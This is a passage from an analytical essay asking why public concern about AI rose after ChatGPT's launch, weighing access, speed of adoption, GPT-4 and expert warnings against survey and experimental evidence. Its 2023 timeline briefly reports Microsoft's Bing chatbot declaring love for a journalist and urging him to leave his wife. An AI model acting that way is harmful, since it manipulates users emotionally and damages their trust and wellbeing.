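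That reason might be that people attribute minds to things that talk. If something seems to have thoughts and intentions, people can wonder whether its intentions are good. Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, thinks "a conversation alone" can lead people to believe that something very unlike a human has a mind. In her research, reported by TrendWatching, people more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. This is only a correlation, and people who already suspect that ChatGPT is conscious may spend more time with it.

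Better evidence comes from an experiment described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). People rated ChatGPT on agency (roughly, the capacity to plan and control oneself) and experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain or pleasure). After seeing three short requests with ChatGPT's answers, they rated it higher on both. They hadn't talked to ChatGPT themselves, so reading someone else's exchange may be enough to raise these ratings. People had plenty of chances to read such exchanges. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues extracted 93,623 requests from screenshots of ChatGPT that users had posted by late March 2023.

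Contact with chatbots may also change how people think about themselves. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found in *Large language models have divergent effects* (2024) that treating language models as human-like strengthened people's perception of their own minds but made the attributes of a mind seem less unique to humans. The same researchers also wrote *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (2026), and one of them wrote in Psychology Today that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like "social actors" in some contexts. This resembles Genevieve Bell's suggestion in 2016 that anxiety about AI was really about what it means for us.

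OpenAI tried to discourage the idea that ChatGPT was a person. Leike explained that the model was meant to make clear it was an AI system and not to claim an identity or abilities it didn't have. The people who ranked its answers during training also favored the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI", though nobody had written it in on purpose. Users in the first months would have read that line often, so if they sensed a mind in ChatGPT, they did so despite the reminders.

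### Mind attribution before and after ChatGPT

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by researchers at the Sentience Institute and several universities, is the best source on whether Americans saw more of a mind in AI after ChatGPT. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025) put the same questions to 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and to 1,169 different adults in April and May 2023. Both samples matched the adult population on age, sex, income, education and ethnicity.

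| Question about existing AI | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks analytically (0–100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Is rational (0–100) | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| Experiences emotions (0–100) | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Has feelings (0–100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| May be harmful to me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| May be harmful to people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| May be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

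All seven rises are statistically significant, but the four in mind attribution are small. Those averages rose by 2 to 4.5 points, while individual answers had a standard deviation of around 30 points. The averages didn't change significantly on a second set of questions, about whether machines have intentions, consciousness, emotions or a mind of their own. The share of people who believed that some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, didn't change significantly either. It was 18.8% in 2023.

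In a further survey of 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, people saw less of a mind in language models than in AI generally. Language models scored 57.7 for analytical thinking, against 67.1 for AI in general that spring, and 31.9 for feelings, against 36.5. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, because the survey defined AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and language models as algorithms that process text, which makes language models sound less intelligent. Even so, if conversation made people see minds, language models should have scored higher, so the result is some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT alarmed people by seeming to have a mind.

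Perceived harm rose more clearly. The largest rise, of eight points, was in the share who thought AI might harm them personally. This fits the access view quite well, since a system people can use at home might affect them. But the personal figure also started lowest, so it had the most room to grow. A great deal also happened between the two surveys. In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed his company's chatbot was sentient, and by April 2023 people had heard about GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause.

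### Whether human-like machines seem more dangerous

The available experiments mostly suggest that seeing more of a mind in AI doesn't make it seem more threatening. So even if ChatGPT did make people see more of a mind in AI, that probably doesn't explain their concern.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like wording changes people's views of AI. The researchers recruited Americans online and had 815 usable responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these texts used human-like language. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered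 questions about AI's effect on society, the loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and who is to blame for harm.

The wording made hardly any difference. With both kinds of system combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive, so a modest effect remains possible. Participants read about AI but didn't talk to it. The study also took place in 2026, when most of them had presumably been reading about thinking machines for years, so one more text may have had little effect.

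A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterward they took a more negative view of its effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers on societal impact were about 147,000 times more likely if views had shifted than if they hadn't. Their answers about losing control of AI didn't clearly change. The test had no comparison group, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, opinion shifted in a single sitting after explicit warnings, but not after human-like wording.

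Human-like design can even make people feel safer. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use different versions of a chatbot that gave financial advice. The more human the chatbot seemed, the more they trusted its competence and goodwill, and the less risky its advice appeared. People who knew a lot about finance, however, saw more risk when the chatbot seemed more human. The risk in this study was losing money on a bad recommendation, which is very different from what people fear AI will do to society, but a design that wins people's trust is unlikely to cause general alarm.

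Earlier studies that Reani and colleagues reviewed had more mixed results. In one, researchers added human features to a gambling machine, which made it seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt in control. People who feel powerless over AI might likewise find it riskier when it seems human. In another study, the perceived risk of a banking assistant neither rose nor fell steadily as its appearance became more human, which is consistent with the familiar unease about machines that look almost human. ChatGPT had no face, so it probably didn't cause this unease.

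Nor does mind attribution require conversation. South Koreans had feared AlphaGo as an "other", and it never said a word to anyone.

### More people worried than had tried it

The main difficulty for the access view is that most worried Americans had never used ChatGPT. In March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of it and 14% had used it, according to a Pew survey summarized in infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023). By mid-July, 18% had used it. Two weeks later, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if that group included every ChatGPT user, about two-thirds of it, or 34% of all adults, had never tried ChatGPT.

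This comparison is slightly unfair to the access view, because 38% of Americans were already mostly concerned in December. The view only has to explain the rise of 14 points, and 18% of Americans had tried ChatGPT. But use can't account for the whole rise either. If people who tried ChatGPT had started out as concerned as everyone else, only 62% of them, or about 11% of the population, could have become mostly concerned. Even if all of them did, three points of the rise would be unexplained. If a third of all users changed their minds, which is still a lot, use would explain six points.

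Age differences make it even less plausible that most users became worried. Among adults who had heard of ChatGPT, about four in ten of those under 30 had used it, compared with only 5% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center found that 61% of the older group were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 42% of the younger group. Older people are often warier of new technology, so this doesn't show that using ChatGPT made young people less worried. But so few older people had used it that hardly any of their worry can have come from using it.

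Calls for action didn't depend on having used ChatGPT either. In Pew Research Center's July survey, two-thirds of people who had heard of ChatGPT worried more that the government would do too little to regulate chatbots than that it would go too far. Only 24% of these respondents had used ChatGPT, so most of those who feared too little regulation had never used it.

Pew's usage figures count only ChatGPT users, and some people will have used a language model in Microsoft's Bing or another product instead. There would have to be a great many of them to change the conclusion.

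### Whether use calms people or calm people use it

People who know AI well tend to be less worried about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several studies that found this. Germans who knew more about AI saw fewer risks and more benefits, and graduate students in computing were more confident about it than the general public. In another study, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to accept self-driving cars and robot surgery, though not autonomous weapons. Palm and colleagues expected the same of people who had used ChatGPT. Their survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024 found that having used ChatGPT was among the main factors associated with how concerned people were about AI.

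This pattern may arise because using a chatbot calms people, who find it helpful or see it make silly mistakes. It may also arise because people who were already calm are more willing to try one. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is good evidence that calm people were readier to try ChatGPT. In mid-December 2022, when at most a tiny share of Americans could have used it, people who had heard a lot about AI were already less concerned than those who had heard a little, and they were probably also the people most likely to try a new chatbot first. Personality traits that presumably predate ChatGPT also seem to matter. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that more neurotic and lonelier people took a less favorable view of AI's large-scale impact.

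There are also hints that using AI calms people. In Pew's surveys, concern rose by three points less between December 2022 and August 2023 among people who had heard a lot about AI, a group that probably included more users, than among those who had heard a little. Miyazaki and colleagues found that people who simply played with ChatGPT tended to post positively about it on Twitter. Neither result is strong evidence. Many people moved from one of Pew's groups to the other during those months, and someone who enjoys playing with a chatbot may still worry about it later.

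The view that direct experience caused alarm is easier to defend if calm people chose to use ChatGPT than if using it calmed them. If using it calmed them, direct experience held concern down, and something else must have raised concern by even more than the polls show. If calm people chose to use it, trying it may still have made them more worried than before, though less worried than everybody else. Concern rose by 16 points in the better-informed group, which is consistent with this.

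The Swiss surveys offer little support for that belief. In Switzerland, mainly women and people with less education became warier of AI. In the United States, men and graduates were more likely to have used ChatGPT. Among Americans who had heard of it, 29% of men and 19% of women had tried it. If the same was true in Switzerland, attitudes changed most in the groups that had used ChatGPT least. Nearly half of the Swiss sample had tried it by the summer of 2023, far more than in the United States, so lack of opportunity is a less likely explanation in Switzerland.

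### Hearing from someone who had tried it

Defenders of the access view can reply that people didn't need to use ChatGPT themselves to be alarmed by it. Journalists, teachers, officials and executives tried it and told others about it. A parent who had never opened ChatGPT could worry after hearing from a school that pupils were using it to cheat. Free access would still be the cause, because without it few of these people could have tried the system.

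People in many lines of work discussed generative AI on Twitter. Miyazaki and colleagues collected about three million English-language tweets about ChatGPT, GPT-3, image generators and similar tools, posted from January 2019 to 26 March 2023. They identified the 30 occupations that users named most often in their profiles. Almost all of these, including teachers, lawyers and salespeople, made up a larger share of the people discussing the tools than of the people in a random sample of tweets. Only streamers (people who broadcast themselves online) made up a smaller share.

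These people mostly passed on enthusiasm. The tweets were generally positive, and more so in occupations that AI was more likely to affect. Illustrators were the main exception, because they objected to companies using artworks to build image generators. A study of American journalists' tweets around ChatGPT's launch also found more positive emotion afterward. Twitter surely exaggerates the enthusiasm, since fans of a new product post about it more than indifferent people do, and much of the growth in positive talk about AI came from cryptocurrency promoters. But if the intermediaries had been frightened by what they saw, their tweets would probably show some sign of it.

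The dates help reconcile this with the reply. The tweets end less than two weeks after GPT-4's release, and most of the rise in public concern seems to have come after January. Intermediaries could have been delighted in December and worried in April, or felt both at once, since a reporter who enjoys using a chatbot may still write about students cheating with it. News articles were more likely to mention danger after the launch than before it, whatever reporters were posting on Twitter.

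Some intermediaries did pass on alarm early. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a member of Congress with a degree in computer science, published an article in The New York Times whose first paragraph ChatGPT had written at his request. The headline said that AI "freaks me out", and Lieu called for a federal agency to regulate it. Several public school systems also banned ChatGPT that winter, and a ban can alarm parents who have no idea what a language model is.

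But there were intermediaries in 2020 too, including journalists at The Guardian and The New York Times, and alarm didn't follow. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to explain why secondhand reports caused alarm in 2023 but not in 2020. The obvious answer is that there were far more of them, and that people heard them from someone they knew and trusted, such as a colleague or a child's teacher. It also helped that anyone who doubted a report could check it in a few minutes, even if most people never did.

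This is the most plausible version of the access view, but it explains concern mostly by what people heard from others rather than by what they saw for themselves. If so, what those others said matters as much as their access to ChatGPT, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that an explicit warning can change minds where a vivid description does not. The Dutch panel survey found no measurable link between negative coverage of ChatGPT and people's opinion of it, but it tracked only the news, not what people heard from friends or at work. A much better test would be a survey that asked people whether someone they knew had shown them ChatGPT and measured their concern before and after.

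## The view that the speed of its spread made the difference

So many people tried ChatGPT within weeks that, in early 2023, others could hear about it from colleagues and teachers. On this view, the pace mattered in itself. If the same number of people had discovered ChatGPT over five years, each might have been just as impressed, but they would not all have been talking about it at once, and anyone it worried would have felt rather alone.

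### Where the user numbers come from

The figure of a million users in about five days comes from OpenAI. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) traces it to a tweet by Sam Altman, and a press account quoted by Willison attributes it to a similar tweet by the company's president. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the figure, but noted that it was imprecise and came from someone with a product to promote.

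At the start of February 2023, UBS analysts released an estimate, based on Similarweb's traffic data, that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. Wodecki (2023) reports in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* that the analysts put unique visitors in the latest month at 123 million, up 116% on the month before. That implies about 57 million in ChatGPT's first full month.

Similarweb estimated these numbers without seeing OpenAI's records. Willison explains in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that the company bases its traffic estimates partly on information collected by browser extensions. He thought the figure in The New York Times was much more reliable. Two people with knowledge of the numbers had told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* (2023)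 gives 616 million visits for January, or nearly 20 million a day, which is about four times the Times figure.

The gap in users may come partly from what each source counted. A visitor can open the page and leave without signing up, and someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. But both sources also give a number of visits, so one of them was probably wrong or out of date. Similarweb's post on the UBS estimate, Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, carries a disclaimer that its data include estimates and extrapolations.

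Journalists made the numbers even less reliable. Wodecki also reports 266 million "total users" for ChatGPT since its launch, the same number Similarweb gives for *visits* in December. The UBS analysts wrote only that they couldn't recall a consumer internet app growing faster, but many reports turned this into a claim that ChatGPT had set a record.

This view does not depend much on the true number of users. Even 30 million in two months is very fast. Picciano notes in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* that Instagram took nearly a year to reach its first 10 million. People who read that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing app in history got the impression that everybody else was using it, and they would have got the same impression even if the figure was wrong.

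### What a fire alarm does

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He considered the alarm itself weak evidence of a fire, since he couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of one and finding that there really was a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people who would hesitate over smoke get up and leave when the alarm rings.

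He based this on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky explains this by "pluralistic ignorance", in which each person tries to look calm while checking on the others, sees only calm faces, and wrongly concludes that nobody else is worried.

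A later study of video footage from several countries, quoted by the podcast Skeptoid, complicates this. It found that bystanders usually step in during real fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But the dangers of AI are much more like the smoke, which could have been steam, than like a fight, which is easy to recognize.

A more serious problem is that something other than embarrassment may have held the students back. A psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a college in New Mexico, reports that students on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while in groups nobody noticed it for over 20 seconds. It adds that people may notice an emergency without interpreting it as one. Some of the students may have sat still because the others' calm convinced them there was no fire.

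If embarrassment was all that kept people quiet about AI, they would have admitted their worry to pollsters all along, and ChatGPT would have changed only what they said in public. That fits Monmouth's 2015 poll, in which 44% of Americans said they worried about AI threatening human existence, when few people were calling for action. It doesn't fit the 14-point rise in Pew's polls, because Pew's panel members mostly answer online, where nobody is watching. Their opinions must have changed, either because they saw that others were worried or for some unrelated reason.

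Yudkowsky's argument therefore explains elite alarm better than public concern. A professor or senator who warns about intelligent machines risks sounding like a crank, and that risk falls when everyone they meet is already discussing the subject. Survey respondents don't risk their reputations by saying they are concerned.

Common knowledge is also more plausible among elites than among the public. Only 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, so the public as a whole can't have had common knowledge of it. (In the Dutch panel, awareness rose from 56% to 88% during the year.) But by that March hardly any technology reporter or member of a legislative committee can have been unaware of ChatGPT, or have thought that the others were unaware of it.

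AlphaGo and GPT-3 fit this account in part. Live broadcasts are very good at creating common knowledge, and South Koreans who watched Lee Sedol lose knew that the whole country was watching too. OpenAI controlled the pace of GPT-3's spread by approving applications from a waiting list, so people who got access could assume that most of their friends had not. China is harder to explain, because the Seoul match had an enormous audience there but the coverage was comparatively relaxed. Common knowledge can help people voice a worry only if they already have it.

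Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to set off a fire alarm. He thought AlphaGo might be smoke under the door, but that people could dispute every such sign until it was too late. He predicted that skeptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a sensible conversation, and that any general panic would be a coincidence, perhaps caused by a Hollywood film. In 2023 some of his readers decided that there had been a fire alarm after all.

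The comparison of ChatGPT to a fire alarm was half right. People who followed technology did come to know that everyone was talking about AI, and skeptics could no longer say that AI couldn't hold a conversation. But everybody knows to head for the exit when a fire alarm sounds, and there was no such agreement about what ChatGPT meant. Yann LeCun didn't think it was even an interesting scientific advance, and those who were worried had no agreed response.

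### How one person can stop a crowd

If people wait for others to speak up first, very similar events can have very different results. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99.

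The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other 99 people's stay the same, the same person still breaks the same window. But nobody will now join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

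Granovetter's general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F stays one person ahead of the number of rioters until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd it is equal to that number as soon as there is one rioter.

A newspaper would describe the first event as a riot by radicals and the second as the act of a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Nearly identical crowds can also behave very differently when their thresholds aren't evenly spaced. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard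 deviation (how widely the thresholds vary) increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

Suppose people join public warnings about AI the way they join riots, once enough others have. A few people did warn about GPT-3, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the extremism researchers at Middlebury. Perhaps many others shared some of their worries but would have spoken only after ten respected colleagues had, which never happened. ChatGPT might then have needed to change only a few minds to set off a reaction that GPT-3 had narrowly failed to cause. In that case, the large difference in how people reacted would not imply an equally large difference between the two systems.

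Nobody has measured anyone's threshold for speaking up about AI, so the threshold model can be fitted to any outcome. Its results also depend less on one or two people if thresholds aren't exact. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives each person a probability of acting that rises as the crowd nears their threshold, instead of having them switch at an exact number. Even when people departed from their thresholds only about 3% of the time, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone would usually join a little early and fill the gap. The effect was stronger in larger groups. So it's unlikely that GPT-3 failed to cause alarm because one or two people were missing, though a wider gap, such as a lack of any senior researchers willing to speak up early, could still have kept alarm from spreading.

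Speed also plays no part in Granovetter's basic model. People who join never leave, so the crowd ends up the same size whether it forms in an hour or a year. Speed matters only if people can drop out, which Macy and Evtushenko allow and which seems realistic for anything that depends on the news. Imagine 60 people who each talk about AI for one week and then lose interest. If they discover it at random times over a year, about one of them will be talking at any moment. If they all discover it in the same week, all 60 will be talking at once, and anyone with a threshold below that will join them. This is probably the best argument for speed, and it explains why GPT-3's slow release could have kept people quiet even if everyone who tried it was impressed.

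It may also matter whether people hear about something from friends or from strangers. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has. If 48 people out of 100 are rioting, this person stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. ChatGPT spread with hardly any marketing, and Korzekwa found no articles that mentioned it before its launch, so people must often have heard about it from someone they knew. AlphaGo's audience may have been larger, but most of them didn't know one another.

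### Products that spread faster

Pokémon GO, a phone game released in July 2016, had already grown faster than ChatGPT did, and Threads, a social network from Meta, grew much faster than either in July 2023.

| Product | Launched | Time to 100 million | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | July 2023 | 5 days | Sign-ups |
| Pokémon GO | July 2016 | 27 days | Downloads |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | About 61 days | Estimated monthly users |
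| Instagram | October 2010 | About 2 years 4 months | Monthly users |

The figures for the other three products come from Korzekwa, who estimated some dates by assuming steady exponential growth. The Threads figure comes from Mark Zuckerberg, whom Reuters cited in *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* (2023). Reuters covered the launch as a commercial fight. Analysts called Threads the first serious threat to Twitter, Elon Musk threatened to sue over trade secrets, and Meta's shares rose 1.2%. The article did not mention any danger to society. That same summer, about half of Americans were mostly concerned about AI.

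As AARP explained, Threads had an advantage because people could sign up with their existing Instagram accounts and invite their followers there to join them. Signing up also takes less commitment than a month of use. Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release. Neither product is closely comparable to ChatGPT, but both show that very rapid adoption can happen without fear.

Cases like Threads leave open whether speed makes people more afraid of something that already worries them. Threads looked very much like Twitter, and people had not spent decades reading novels in which social networks destroy humanity. A proper test would require a chatbot, and DeepSeek's, which spread suddenly in 2025, comes much closer than Threads does.

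### Attention first, worry later

ChatGPT's rapid spread got people's attention. If it also worried them, their worry should have risen when growth was fastest, which can be checked by comparing dates.

The speed of ChatGPT's spread didn't make the difference, because most of the increase in concern seems to have come after January, as growth was slowing. By Similarweb's count, visits rose 132% from December to January, from 266 million to 616 million, and another 62.5% in February, when the site had 153 million unique visitors. In June, according to Fortune (2023), traffic fell by 9.7% worldwide and by 10.3% in the United States. Pew's first poll to show the rise in concern came a few weeks later.

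A defender of the speed view could reply that worry takes time to develop, since people had to notice how many others were using ChatGPT before they started asking what it would do to schools or jobs. That's plausible, but with a delay of several months, many other things could also have caused the alarm, including GPT-4.

The later figures also fit this view poorly. ChatGPT kept spreading, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Yet American concern about AI was roughly the same that summer as two years earlier. If concern depended on the number of users, it should have kept rising. The common-knowledge version of the view fits better, because once everybody knows that everybody has heard of ChatGPT, more users don't add to that knowledge.

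Speed could have caused worry by leaving institutions no time to prepare. A school can adapt to a new technology over several years, but ChatGPT appeared in the middle of a school year, and some school systems banned it within weeks. Schools would have found it easier to deal with the same number of students cheating if the students had started gradually. Pollsters don't seem to have asked people whether the pace was what bothered them.

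### The rush to compete

Technology companies were among the first to react to ChatGPT's growth. By February 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Baidu were all hurrying to respond, and in March Google launched its own chatbot, Bard. The New York Times column that reported the figure of 30 million users called the rush an "arms race", a phrase that suggests danger. AlphaGo had led governments to compete over research budgets, but it didn't lead to a rush of products that ordinary people could use.

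Some observers worried about the hurry itself. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization in New York, spoke of "toxic competition" and "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them. West also wanted people to focus on harms that AI was already causing before more distant ones, so concern about the hurry was not limited to people who expected superintelligent machines.

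Unlike the rest of the speed view, this argument explains why Threads was different. Threads also threatened a rival, but a hastily built social network might lose messages or lack a search function, as Threads did, and few people would see that as a danger to society. A hastily released AI system could be dangerous in ways its makers hadn't foreseen, and ChatGPT's makers had already failed to predict even its popularity.

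But it is hard to say how much ChatGPT's growth contributed to the rush. Willison notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, so they were already competing before it came out. West is also a professional critic of the industry, and she was speaking in November 2023, months after public concern had risen. The polls from that spring and summer asked people about jobs, regulation and extinction, not whether they thought the companies were moving too fast for safety. The haste did give people calling for action a concrete complaint, since a government can do something about companies releasing products too early but very little about the products' popularity.

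## The view that GPT-4 and expert warnings raised the alarm

Most of the rise in Americans' concern seems to have come after January 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known. GPT-4 was released in March, and over the next few weeks some of the leading creators of modern AI began to warn that it might end in disaster. Perhaps those events raised the alarm, and people attribute it to ChatGPT only because ChatGPT came first.

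GPT-4 and the expert warnings could have raised alarm in two ways. People may have seen a stronger model within four months of ChatGPT and concluded that the technology was moving frighteningly fast. Or they may have taken their opinion from the eminent researchers who issued warnings. Each could have happened without the other. Someone who saw a scientist's warning on the evening news, for example, could have become alarmed without knowing what GPT-4 was.

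### February to November 2023

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 February | Kevin Roose of The New York Times, then Microsoft | Roose published a two-hour exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife; Microsoft then capped the length of chats | Roose feared that such systems would learn to manipulate people; Microsoft explained that long chats confused the model |
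| 14 March | OpenAI | Released GPT-4 but kept its size and training data secret | Competition and safety |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, with signers including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Called for a pause of at least six months in training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Companies were racing to build systems that even their makers couldn't understand or control |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data; OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April | A data leak, no legal basis for collecting personal data, and no age checks |
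| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton | Announced that he had left Google | He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI |
| 16 May | A US Senate subcommittee | Questioned Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and an executive from IBM | Senators felt that Congress had acted too late on social media |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Many experts had voiced this fear only in private |
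| 1–2 November | The British government, with 27 other countries and the European Union | Met at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration | The most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm |

These people weren't all worried about the same thing. The Italian regulator let ChatGPT return once OpenAI had added an age check and given people a way to object to its use of their data. Its order had nothing to do with GPT-4 or superhuman machines. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearing, opened it with a point about fakery, playing a clone of his own voice reading a text by ChatGPT. Senators also asked about elections and jobs.

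Talk of extinction quickly became respectable. On 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that a six-month pause was far too little and that on the present course everyone on Earth would die. When a reporter put this to the White House press secretary the next day, people in the briefing room laughed. Two months later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had kept such worries private. Their earlier silence closely resembles the pluralistic ignorance in Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms.

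Politicians picked the statement up just as quickly. The British government announced its summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, though it had probably begun planning earlier. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud to the European Parliament. At Bletchley, world leaders also asked for a scientific review of the evidence, which led to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and its predecessor. (Not every influence was so scholarly. An aide to President Biden told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.)

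### A second model within four months

GPT-4 gave people a second system to compare with ChatGPT, so they could judge how fast AI was improving. Someone who dismissed ChatGPT in December because it made silly mistakes had reason to reconsider in March, when GPT-4 made fewer of them. Even people unimpressed by both could wonder what the next system would do. AlphaGo had also improved quickly, but only at Go.

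GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, which made progress look faster than it was. The model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, and GPT-4 finished that August, three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI then spent half a year testing and adjusting GPT-4. The gap between the releases therefore reflected OpenAI's schedule more than its research. The argument can still explain public alarm, since people could only react to the progress they saw.

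A bigger difficulty is that few people used GPT-4 directly. In ChatGPT, it was available only to subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Others could use it in Bing, and some had done so unknowingly before 14 March, when Microsoft revealed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4. So the chatbot that unsettled Roose in February ran on GPT-4, and no poll from that spring can neatly separate the effect of Bing's chatbot from that of GPT-4.

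Social media posts give little sign that a better model frightened people. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 145,219 posts about ChatGPT from the Chinese network Weibo, 90,476 from before GPT-4's release and 54,743 from the seven weeks after it. The researchers used software to label each post positive, negative or neutral.

| Subject of posts | Positive before GPT-4 | Positive after | Negative before GPT-4 | Negative after |
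|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and education | 2.3% | 4.4% | 15% | 12.2% |
| Exams and cheating | 2.1% | 5.9% | 41.9% | 23.7% |

In posts about homework, the positive share rose from 4.7% to 17.9%, while the negative share hardly changed. Posts about AI in general were mostly neutral before GPT-4 (18.4% negative, 7.6% positive), and the neutral share then fell significantly. Tian and colleagues think GPT-4 prompted people to take sides, both for and against. They also found the word "safe" more often in these posts, which could be a sign of worry. Attitudes in posts about law and ethics stayed the same.

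The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the model because it had improved. They may be right, but only 5,780 users posted in both periods, and about three-quarters of those who posted after GPT-4's release hadn't posted before it. The averages could therefore have changed without anybody changing their mind. Complaints about cheating may also have peaked in February, when a new school term began. And OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Weibo posts aren't a close guide to American or European opinion.

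Small improvements to ChatGPT didn't frighten Twitter users either. OpenAI announced five updates in the product's first two and a half months, and *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (2023) found that tweets became slightly more positive for a short time after each one. These updates were minor compared with GPT-4, but most users who notice that a product has improved are probably pleased, and seeing the improvement as a threat takes a further step.

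### What the experts said had changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio were among the researchers who took that step in public. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, so people could hardly say they didn't understand the technology.

Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. According to an interview in MIT Technology Review that week, the new language models, and GPT-4 in particular, had changed his view. But the example he gave Wired was PaLM, a Google model that had astonished him by explaining a joke he had made up. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, well before ChatGPT, and the public couldn't use it at the time.

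Hinton's other reason, which didn't depend on any one product, was that neural networks can share what they learn faster than people can. People have to talk or write, while identical copies of a network can each study different material and then exchange their parameters, so that every copy soon knows what any of them has learned. Hinton had long assumed that computers would improve by becoming more like brains, but he now suspected that they already had a better way of learning.

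In an April 2023 blog post about why he signed the pause letter, Bengio wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier and that progress had accelerated unexpectedly. In later talks he traced his change of mind to the first months of 2023, after ChatGPT came out. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that people had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years.

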